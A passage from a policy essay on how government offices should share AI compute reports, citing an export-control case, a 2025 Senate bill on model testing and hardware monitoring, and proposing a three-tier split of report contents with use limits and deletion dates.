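The case for sharing is strongest where export control and safety overlap. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite the New York Times, Commerce agents investigated it for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, until 23 November 2026. If a safety office had held records of where such a company's chips were and who used them, it would have been hard to justify withholding those records from the investigators.

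However, the same case also shows the risk of leaving the decision to officials' discretion. The Times reported that the handover followed contact from lawyers for Nvidia, which counted Megaspeed as a major customer. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. Written conditions and a record of each request would make such a claim easier to check.

Sharing can benefit the companies too. An intelligence agency that knows where the largest clusters are can warn their operators about sabotage or attempts to steal a model. Reporting once also takes less work than answering five offices separately. Energy planners would gain less than the table of interested offices suggests, because the 2024 proposal covered only the next six months and new power lines take years to build.

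The main argument against wide sharing is that a complete file would describe where the most valuable models are, who holds their weights and how the company guards them. Each additional copy would give thieves another chance to steal that information. Companies may also worry about the government's plans for them. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and develop plans for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud use. Biometric Update reports that the department would also draw up options for government oversight, including possible nationalisation. A company that expected its report to inform such a plan would have reason to answer each question as narrowly as the law allowed.

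Use limits matter more when the government cannot learn the same facts elsewhere. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so its owner can hardly hide it from the electricity company or the planning authority. Limiting the use of reports that it exists would therefore achieve little. Customers' names, training plans and security weaknesses are much harder to discover from outside, and the government depends on the company to describe them fully.

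A drafter could therefore divide a compute report into three parts:

- The company's name, its main owners and whether it has crossed the threshold. Any agency could use these for any lawful purpose, and most could be public.
- The size and location of each cluster. A closed list would allow safety, physical protection and energy planning, with export control if the legislature chooses to include it.
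- Customers, training plans, test results and security measures. Only the safety office would hold these, and other offices would have to make a specific request for each case.

The third part also needs the earliest deletion date. A training plan is of little use to a safety office once the model is finished and tested, but a competitor or a foreign government could still learn from it.
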